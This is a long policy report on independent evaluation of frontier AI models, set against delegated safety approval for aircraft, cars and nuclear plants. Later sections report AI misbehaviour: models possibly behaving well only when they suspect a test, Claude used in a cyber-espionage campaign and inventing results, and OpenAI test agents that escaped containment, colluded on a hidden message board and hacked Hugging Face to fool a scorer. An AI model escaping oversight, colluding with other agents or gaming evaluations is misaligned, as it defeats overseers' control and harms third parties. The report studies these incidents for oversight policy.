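A company that signs the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to running its own tests. It may do without outside tests for a particular risk if it can show that the model is about as safe as a suitable earlier model, or safer. It may also do without them if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, but could not appoint one. In that case, it must take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

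The exception for similar models has the same weakness as Anthropic's own comparisons of new models with old ones, but it would let a mistake about the old model escape outside review as well.

The exception for failed searches makes it hard for regulators to decide how strictly to define a "qualified" or "independent" evaluator. If the definition is very strict, few organisations will meet it, and developers will find it easier to report that nobody suitable was available. If it is loose, a developer can meet the requirement with a friendly or inexperienced evaluator.

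The Code also requires signatories to give enough outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model after release, again unless it is similar to a safe earlier one. Signatories must not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for what they publish, provided the evaluators keep to certain conditions. This partly addresses evaluators' reliance on the company for future access, although the company still chooses among the applicants.

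### How the AI Office plans to score evaluators

The AI Office has begun to work out which evaluators count as qualified and independent. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited applications for a workshop on the subject. It gave applicants nine days in June to respond and asked for experience in evaluating systemic risks or a record of influential work on AI governance. The rules under discussion would apply to evaluators that developers engage, but not to the Act's scientific panel or to experts the Commission appoints for its own evaluations.

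At an online workshop on 15 July, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* introduces the workshop report, published on 21 October, and defines independence as freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants mostly liked the proposal but asked for clarifications and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and managerial independence. The AI Office says its answers reflect its current views and may change as the field develops.

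Scoring is a sensible approach because independence comes in degrees, and a yes-or-no test would force the AI Office to treat a donor-funded nonprofit and a university laboratory with one industry grant as equals or opposites. With a single total, however, an evaluator with excellent biologists and close ties to the developer could score the same as one with no ties and no biologists, though a regulator should read their reports very differently. Separate scores for expertise and independence would avoid this. It is also unclear whether "operational influence" in the definition covers an evaluator that takes no money from a developer and has its own managers, but may still fear losing access.

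The next workshop, in January 2027, will cover embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November asks what these evaluators should be able to see, including models that a company uses only internally, and on what grounds and for how long a developer may delay or redact their findings. It also raises cooling-off periods and rotation of individual evaluators, which financial regulators use to keep auditors from getting too close to their clients. Another question is whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade the evaluators, which would give developers less freedom to decide whose judgment counts.

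### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Evaluators have proposed their own terms. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators. On 18 September more than a hundred researchers and leaders of organisations replied with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They also include Arvind Narayanan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had been on opposite sides of the dispute over evidence-based AI policy.

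The letter sets five minimum conditions. Evaluators must be meaningfully independent, with full editorial control, and may not accept a reward that depends on their findings. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report disagreements. Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms, and companies may redact only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. Their access should match that of the company's highly privileged staff.

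These conditions cover ownership, payment and control over publication, and the protection from retaliation should make evaluators less afraid of losing access. Personal ties fall only under a general duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. The funding condition goes further than the EU Code. Many signatories work for evaluators that would benefit if companies had to embed them, which is a reason to scrutinise the first condition in particular. That condition bars evaluators that have other significant business with a developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Accenture, a large consultancy, has partnered with Anthropic since 2025 to bring Anthropic's models to corporate customers, so it is hard to see how it would qualify under the letter. Anthropic's own independence criteria rule out holding equity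 in the company and depending on it financially or operationally, and a consultancy of Accenture's size might well meet them.

### Bak-Coleman's criticism

The letter cites a more detailed standard, AEF-1, as an example of how to write down such conditions. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman had argued in a blog post on 28 November that the Forum's members have close ties to the AI industry through donors and through staff who move between the two. People involved in the project responded by pointing to AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published five days later, concludes that the standard makes matters look better than they are.

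The most specific complaint is that the AEF-1 checklist's employment question covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. It misses someone who left the developer last month, recently consulted for it or is waiting for a job offer from it. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests in the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found that one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during an assessment of the company, and that METR had still correctly answered "No" on the checklist. In another case, a researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report that covered OpenAI, and the checklist did not mention the earlier job.

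A second gap is that AEF-1 forbids the developer under evaluation to control the evaluator but does not expressly forbid a rival to do so. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its embedded assessors would be Goodfire, a research company in which Anthropic had invested in April 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, and Bak-Coleman acknowledges that nothing public shows Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The American Heart Association's stricter rules treat a tie to a competing manufacturer as relevant, and experts with such a tie may join a discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

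Bak-Coleman is right about the checklist, but AEF-1 also has a general rule that evaluators must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. A conscientious evaluator would disclose a pending job offer under that rule. METR seems to have done so, since Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's own report. Specific questions matter more for evaluators who would rather not disclose such an offer. Adding a question about the past four years and any current job talks would take very little effort.

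Even when an evaluator discloses that they were discussing a job with the company, a legislator still has to guess how much this affected the findings. Medical bodies can remove a conflicted expert from the vote because they have others to call on. Few people can evaluate frontier models, so a strict ban on evaluators who recently worked for an AI company might exclude many of the most capable people. A rule that barred them only from evaluating their former employer would exclude fewer.

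### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's work at Anthropic shows how the different kinds of dependence affect findings. In August 2026 Anthropic published its second Risk Report, a 186-page document covering its models from February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report from a security specialist's point of view, Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers, the AI filters that look for dangerous requests, had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. The disclosure is to Anthropic's credit, but it also means that the company's earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk assumed customers' requests were better protected than they were.

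One section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives a low rating to the risk that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe in a high-stakes setting. It supports that rating with a chain of eight claims, including that Anthropic's models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably contain the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The section also includes a review by Claude, the model family under assessment.

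Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their only evidence was the internal version of the Risk Report, which contains material missing from the public one, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. After Anthropic commented, METR changed some wording and improved a point of method but kept all its conclusions.

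METR's best guess was that Anthropic had the level of risk right. It based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to do catastrophic damage, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training preventing it. This makes METR's agreement less reassuring, because capabilities grow. The rating applied to models as of July 2026, and Anthropic has since released more capable ones.

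Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A finding of low risk provides little evidence if the method would probably have produced the same finding when the risk was higher.

Anthropic supports its claim about undetected misalignment with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It considers each argument alone enough to make such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If someone initially sees a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, four independent arguments that each reduce the odds by a factor of three would lower that probability to about 0.3%. If the arguments all share one weakness, so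 that together they are worth no more than one of them, the probability would fall only to about 8%. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could weaken several of the arguments at once. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its assessment, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Examples that Anthropic included in the internal version of the report but withheld from the public led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This did not change METR's view of the overall risk, which rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities, but safety will depend more on monitoring as capabilities grow. A legislator with only the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring and would have had no way of knowing it.

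Anthropic's veto also limits how much readers can infer from the review, even though Anthropic did not use it. When a company can suppress reviews, the public sees only the ones it allows. METR reduced the problem by disclosing the veto, and the review was critical enough to show that Anthropic would tolerate some criticism. The review would have been better evidence if Anthropic had given up the veto before seeing the text.

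### More access and more redaction

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of a report arguing that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that Anthropic's first full Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about models that automate research and development. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents that developers use internally. Working with several companies makes METR less dependent on any one of them.

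In October 2026 Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices. They received company equipment and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto over the findings, but it can still require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides which passages fall into them.

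METR published two documents under the new terms on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers another part of the August report, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

| METR's publication | What METR saw | What Anthropic could remove | Conclusion |
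|---|---|---|---|
| Review of misalignment section, October | Internal Risk Report only | Anything, or the whole review; it removed nothing | Risk probably low, but the report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
| Review of automated research section, November | Private version of the Risk Report and extensive unpublished data | Non-public information | Risk low, but models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |
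| Assessment of research speed-up, November | Same high level of access | Non-public information; it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative | Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations |

METR's greater access thus came with less freedom to show its evidence. Anthropic said the redactions in the assessment were meant to remove information that could help other developers advance faster. That is a serious reason, and for anyone worried about a race between companies, it concerns safety as well as commercial interests. It also probably falls within the Forum's exception for intellectual property. But the redactions leave a legislator relying on METR's judgment about evidence that, as METR acknowledges, both its own researchers and Anthropic's found hard to interpret. Cotra's argument for publishing evidence is strongest in such cases.

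METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table reveals much less than the evidence itself would, but officials can use it to ask Anthropic for specific items. In Europe, the AI Office could demand many of them under the AI Act. SB 53 gives Californian officials no comparable power to order a developer to hand over an evaluator's full evidence.

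Anthropic compares the arrangement with banking, where government examiners work inside the banks they supervise. In aviation, by contrast, manufacturers' own employees do part of the regulator's approval work. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, but Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has there. Gyges wrote this a month before METR's team moved in, and also thought METR had too few staff for the job. METR's criticisms since then suggest that relying on Anthropic for access has not silenced it, though outsiders cannot tell whether it has softened any of them. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence. Public funding and a legal right of access would answer much of Gyges's objection.

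Access and independence also do not guarantee a good test, as Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out at a conference in October, according to EconoTimes. Results are hard to compare when evaluators use inconsistent methods, and evaluators who test a model without the software that lets it act as an agent may underestimate what it can do.

### Deadlines under the White House accord

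The US government has so far relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, pledging, in Anthropic's words, to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

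The auditors will therefore start work a month before the standards are due. Until then, they can check a company against its own policies or against criteria it agrees on with the auditor, which will make six audits hard to compare. "Independent" will also need a definition, since a firm that sells other services to a developer, a nonprofit that needs the developer's permission for access, and an auditor under a strict publication ban could all claim to be independent. SB 1047 would have left that definition to a state agency with the power to write binding rules. The accord is voluntary, so missing either deadline would not in itself break any law.

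## Approval work done by manufacturers: aircraft, cars and nuclear plants

In US aviation, a manufacturer's own employees check its work and approve much of a new aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whereas in METR's arrangement with Anthropic, outsiders check the company's work from the inside. US carmakers certify the safety of their own cars, and the operator of a nuclear plant has to write the argument that the plant is safe.

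| | Who sets the test | Who runs it | Who sees the data | Who can stop operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft | The FAA, though the manufacturer proposes how to show compliance | Mostly the manufacturer | The manufacturer, and the FAA for what it receives or asks for | The FAA, by grounding the aircraft |
| US car safety | The federal road safety agency | The manufacturer; the agency tests some cars already on sale | The manufacturer, and the agency on demand | The agency, by ordering a recall |
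| EU cars | EU law | A testing organisation, often at the manufacturer's site | The manufacturer, the testing organisation and a national authority | National authorities and, since 2020, the European Commission |
| Nuclear plants | The regulator sets goals or limits; the operator chooses how to show it meets them | The operator; the regulator repeats some calculations | The operator and the regulator | The operator or the regulator |

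### Why the FAA delegates approvals

A new airliner's design needs a type certificate, its factory needs a production certificate, and each finished plane needs an airworthiness certificate, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021) explains. To get the type certificate, the manufacturer must show through analysis, tests or both that the design meets the FAA's regulations. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets a unit of the manufacturer's employees decide whether the manufacturer has shown compliance on many of these points.

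The FAA would struggle to do this work itself. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 47 staff, while the Boeing unit had 1,500 (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight*). In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that taking back all delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Company engineers also know a design far better than an official who first sees it in a file of test results.

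The Joint Authorities Technical Review, whose members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, supports this defence in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Its members noted that most authorities delegate, and thought that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged. They also credited the FAA's certification process with a major role in aviation's safety record, which was then one fatal airliner crash worldwide for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. That record is a serious argument for delegation, although nobody knows how the same aircraft would have fared under a different system.

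### What Boeing assumed about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the plane's nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the tail stabilizer to bring the nose down. MCAS acted on a reading from one of two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

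Boeing had to rate how serious it would be if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, and chose "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a set of recommendations from the US accident investigation board, traces this rating to Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the problem, be able to counter it without exceptional skill or strength, act immediately, and follow the procedures they had memorised. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models. They agreed with FAA guidance, so an FAA engineer who checked them against it would have found nothing wrong.

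The rating determined how reliable the system had to be. On the scale manufacturers commonly use, a failure with major effects may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. A catastrophic failure may occur no more than once in a billion hours, and no single fault may cause it. A fleet of 350 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year could have about ten major failures a year, but should have a catastrophic one less than once in 900 years. Relying on a single sensor was acceptable only if pilots could be counted on to correct its errors.

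Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. It didn't simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have shaken the control column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. In service, three crews faced all of this at once, and none of them responded as Boeing had assumed. Two of the crews crashed, and the third had flown the first of the two aircraft safely the day before it crashed.

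### What the FAA did not learn

In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and gave it much more power to push the nose down. FAA test pilots knew about the change, but the FAA engineer who recommended delegating oversight of the system to Boeing did not, and neither did the official who agreed to leave MCAS out of the flight manual. These details come from *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, The Columbian's account of a 2020 timeline by the transportation department's inspector general. Boeing had decided in 2013 to present MCAS as a change to an existing system so that the FAA would not require more pilot training. In late 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By March 2017 there were 91 plans, and the FAA had delegated them all.

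Boeing also had two analyses that it did not submit to the FAA. One described a failure of the sensor as potentially catastrophic but extremely unlikely. The other, from 2016, concluded that an unwanted activation would be catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten seconds to react. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator. They called it inexcusable that Boeing had withheld this result, but acknowledged that no rule had required Boeing to share it.

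In 2016, a Boeing employee who represented the FAA raised concerns inside the company about repeated activations and faulty sensor data, but did not pass them on to the FAA. Both problems contributed to the crashes.

### The crashes and the investigations

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA then issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to deal with the stabilizer. In December its staff calculated that without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing revised the software. In January 2019 the FAA first analyzed MCAS in detail. According to Gates, it concluded in a draft report that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood how the system worked from Boeing's safety assessment. Managers were still reviewing the draft on 10 March,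 when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people. They never finished it, because they considered it "overtaken by events".

Two days after the second MAX crash, the FAA still said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. It grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the EU and Canada had acted. Boeing had to show that the design was safe before the FAA certified it, but after certification the FAA behaved as if someone had to show that the aircraft was dangerous before it could be grounded.

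The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the approval process, but that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS. The process relied on the manufacturer to identify significant changes to an older model, and Boeing had not identified MCAS as one. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the rules for modified aircraft worked well for separate changes but did not adequately cover their combined effects, and that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety documents as MCAS changed.

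The main weakness was that the FAA chose what to delegate based on Boeing's description of the aircraft. An official who believes a system is a minor modification has little reason to examine it personally. More government staff would have helped only if managers had listened to them. The House staff reported several cases, involving various Boeing aircraft, in which FAA managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour.

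### The 2020 reform

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems and to assess flight controls using realistic pilot responses to alerts, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*. It also provided over $75 million for technical experts at the FAA. The FAA may no longer delegate safety findings on an airliner's critical features until it has checked the underlying assumptions about human behaviour, a restriction that directly addresses what went wrong with MCAS.

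The act kept delegation but made it unlawful to put undue pressure on employees who act for the FAA. Congress also repealed 2018 provisions that directed the agency to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation.

Testing by the regulator can also be unreliable if the company influences it. The Senate Commerce Committee's investigators found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's own simulator tests of pilot reactions while the agency was deciding whether the revised MAX could fly again. The FAA allowed the plane to return to service in November 2020.

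### Boeing's authority in 2025 and 2026

A different failure followed in January 2024, when a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because of how Boeing had built the plane. That October, the Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) judged those processes "not effective".

The FAA withdrew Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). In July 2026, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing them for all new planes of both models. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that Boeing and the FAA had been making similar findings. Alternating weeks was a sensible test, because the FAA could see whether Boeing's inspectors were more lenient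 than its own. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing them, and a few months of similar results are weak evidence about rare defects.

These certificates confirm that a finished plane matches its approved design, so this decision did not involve the kind of judgment that failed with MCAS. The approval of a smaller version, the MAX-7, on 3 August 2026 is better evidence of how the FAA now assesses designs. The FAA (2026) stated that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors for that approval, which took almost a decade.

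In June 2026 the inspector general still listed two of the 14 recommendations from the MAX investigation as open, including one to update the rules for modified aircraft. In November the inspector general began another audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

### Self-certification and type approval for cars

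Under a 1966 law, a US carmaker certifies that its own cars meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration writes the standards but does not approve a car before sale. The manufacturer doesn't have to run the agency's official crash test. It can rely on computer simulations, for example, as long as it takes reasonable care and the car would pass the official test. The agency buys some cars from dealers to test and can order a recall.

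If a manufacturer contests a recall over a safety defect, the government has to prove its case in court. In 1988 a federal appeals court upheld General Motors' win in a case over more than a million cars. The government had alleged that their rear wheels locked too early in braking. Self-certification gets cars to market quickly, but it leaves the regulator with the burden of proof once people are driving them.

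In the EU, a manufacturer needs approval from a national authority before it can sell a new type of car. A testing organisation that the authority has designated runs the tests or watches the manufacturer run them, and the manufacturer pays. This puts the burden on the manufacturer. But approval in one member state is valid in all of them, so a company can choose the authority and testers it prefers.

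US emissions rules are closer to the European system than US safety rules are. A carmaker needs a certificate from the EPA before it can sell a car, and the agency grants the certificate largely on the basis of the company's own tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars had therefore received official approval in both the United States and Europe.

### How researchers exposed Volkswagen

Official emissions tests took place in a laboratory, where a driver followed a published pattern of speeds with the car's wheels turning on rollers. Volkswagen's software detected the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. It turned the pollution controls up during the test and down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

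The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, expected diesel cars to be cleaner in the US than in Europe and hoped to use the results to persuade European regulators to be stricter. It paid researchers at West Virginia University to fit three cars with portable measuring equipment and drive them on ordinary roads. In their 2014 report, a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the US emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and a Passat by a factor of 5 to 20. Both cars had passed tests in the California air regulator's laboratory.

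Differences this large are unlikely to come from chance or a badly tuned engine, even in a sample of only three cars. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, which made it much harder to blame the equipment or argue that no diesel could pass outside a laboratory.

The road tests didn't show why the Volkswagens failed. For more than a year, the company blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and it recalled cars for a software update that didn't solve the problem. California and the EPA then refused to approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the results. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, and about 11 million cars worldwide had the software used to carry it out. Independent researchers found the evidence of a problem, but Volkswagen didn't explain it until regulators used their power to block sales.

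In 2011 the European Commission's research centre published road tests in which diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than in the laboratory, but national authorities did not then look for illegal software. The EU added a road test to its approval process in 2017. Since 2020 the Commission has also been able to test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

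### The nuclear safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure in nuclear power and aerospace. A broad claim is split into narrower ones about components, procedures and operating conditions, and an argument connects each claim to evidence such as test results or calculations.

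In Britain, a nuclear operator must write a safety case, keep it up to date and stay within the limits it sets, as a condition of the operator's licence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation assesses the case and can order a shutdown. In 2018 EDF inspected a reactor at its Hunterston B plant in Scotland. The reactor's core was built of graphite bricks, which crack with age. The safety case allowed about 350 cracks, but the inspection suggested about 370. EDF kept the reactor shut while it prepared a new case.

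EDF's central claim was that the control rods could still enter the core and shut the reactor down during a severe earthquake. It argued that even many more cracks would not distort the channels enough to block the rods. Its evidence included inspections, computer models and shaking tests on a quarter-scale model of the core. The regulator let the reactor restart in August 2020 for about six months of operation. EDF had the burden of proof throughout, and the 350-crack limit had set in advance how many cracks would require a new argument.

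People can also write a safety case to justify a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades. They missed the hazard that probably caused the fire.

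Lee and colleagues think the safety case method is harder to apply to AI. A classical safety case relies on a precise specification, known ways of failing and a stable design. Developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training, and an outside supplier may update the model without the knowledge of the organisation using it. There may also be no agreed correct result to test against, so the argument is often comparative, for example that the new system is no worse than an existing one. Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates and continual updates for safety cases, which would make the reasoning easier to inspect.

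### The regulator's own calculations

Nuclear regulators also check some of the operator's analysis by repeating it. In the US, a company applying for a licence submits a safety analysis, and staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) run confirmatory calculations for selected accidents, using the agency's own computer programs. For many reactors, the metal tubes around the fuel must stay below 2,200°F if the reactor loses its cooling water. Suppose the company predicts a peak of 1,900°F. If the NRC's program gives 1,950°F, a serious programming error in the company's model is less likely. If it gives 2,150°F, the result is still within the limit, but staff would want to know why the figures differ before trusting either one.

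The NRC's calculations take far less work than repeating the whole analysis because the NRC can concentrate on the accidents that matter most. But they may use the same company figures for the plant as the company's own calculations, and a regulator can only test for hazards it knows about. In 2008 the operator of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, far above the height the plant was designed for. It reported the figure to Japan's regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami that caused the meltdowns.

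Even a regulator with good reason for concern may hesitate to stop a plant. In autumn 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse in Ohio and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year. The operator wanted to wait for a planned shutdown in the spring, and the two sides settled on mid-February. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the lid, leaving about a centimetre of steel to contain the reactor's pressure. The operator later admitted that employees had given the NRC false information about earlier inspections. The NRC's inspector general also blamed the agency, concluding in 2002 that it had in effect demanded absolute proof of a problem before closing a plant, when a lack of reasonable assurance of safety should have been enough.

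## Incident reports and evidence from systems in use

Regulators learned what was wrong with the 737 MAX mainly from two crashes. No AI system has caused a disaster on that scale, but companies have begun to publish accounts of attacks and accidents involving their models. The EU and California now require companies to report some incidents. These reports describe real events, unlike forecasts and most test results, but the details come largely from the developer's own records.

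### What one incident can prove

An incident report is like a case report in medicine, in which a doctor describes what happened to one patient. One well-documented case can refute a claim that something cannot happen. If a company believes its test environment is sealed, a single escape proves it wrong, and the report may reveal a weakness nobody had thought to test for.

A case report cannot show how often similar incidents happen. Aviation authorities can calculate a rate of fatal crashes because airlines count their flights and a crash is hard to hide. Outsiders do not know how many times AI agents have run without trouble, and incidents that go unnoticed are never reported.

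It is also hard to tell from one case what would have happened without AI. A hacker who used a model might have succeeded with older tools, so the case is weak evidence of marginal risk. This problem matters less when agents act against their developer's wishes, because there may be no human attacker who could have done the same thing another way.

### Anthropic's report on a spying campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers used its model Claude to attack other organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. Qasim (2025) reported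 in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* that the attackers breached a small number of the targets.

Anthropic also reported that people still made the main decisions, at about four to six points in each attack, and that Claude sometimes invented results, such as login details that did not work.

Security researchers complained that the report lacked indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other organisations check whether the same intruders have breached their systems. Without these, outside analysts could not test the attribution to China. Anthropic said it had notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so others may have seen more evidence. But security companies routinely publish such indicators, and doing so seldom helps anyone carry out an attack.

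Anthropic also corrected its announcement a day after publishing it. It had first reported that the attack made thousands of requests per second, but the attack made thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Sceptical readers might have doubted the first figure, but they could not have corrected it without the logs.

The report is fairly good evidence that hackers used Claude to break into some organisations, because Anthropic had the records and was admitting that its safeguards had failed. The claim that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work is harder to interpret, because it depends on how work is measured. Suppose a person spends two hours planning an attack and entering 100 commands, and a model then runs 900 commands in ten minutes. The model has done 90% of the work measured by commands, but only about 8% measured by time. The report also cannot show how many of the 30 targets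 the group would have breached without Claude, since state-sponsored hackers were breaking into such organisations long before they had language models.

Members of Congress took up the report quickly. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wrote on social media that AI would "destroy us" unless regulation became a national priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that people seeking regulatory capture were manipulating Murphy. Andrew Garbarino, who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify. Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team that tests models for such dangers, testified instead, on 17 December. Garbarino's response suited the evidence better than Murphy's, because one company's account of one campaign is a good reason to question the company but provides little evidence about how soon AI might cause the destruction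 Murphy warned of.

### Two accounts of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. KQED reported that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

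Two longer accounts appeared on 26 August. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's was 37 pages and the one by METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, was 91. OpenAI's account covered a longer period and more of the company's own failures. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI traced the agents' behaviour back to May and called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. The company admitted that it had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping from their test environments (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)).

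METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

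These figures give a rough idea of how often agents misbehaved, which is unusual for an incident report. Only a small minority of the agents used the board, but of the 533 already active there before the attack, more than 90% took part. Neither figure would necessarily apply to another test, because many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, which pushed them to look for ways to cheat.

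OpenAI and METR emphasise different motives for the attack. OpenAI said early on that the agents were acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and Fortune (2026) described them in July as looking for answers. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. If METR is right, storing the answers more securely would not remove the main reason for the attack.

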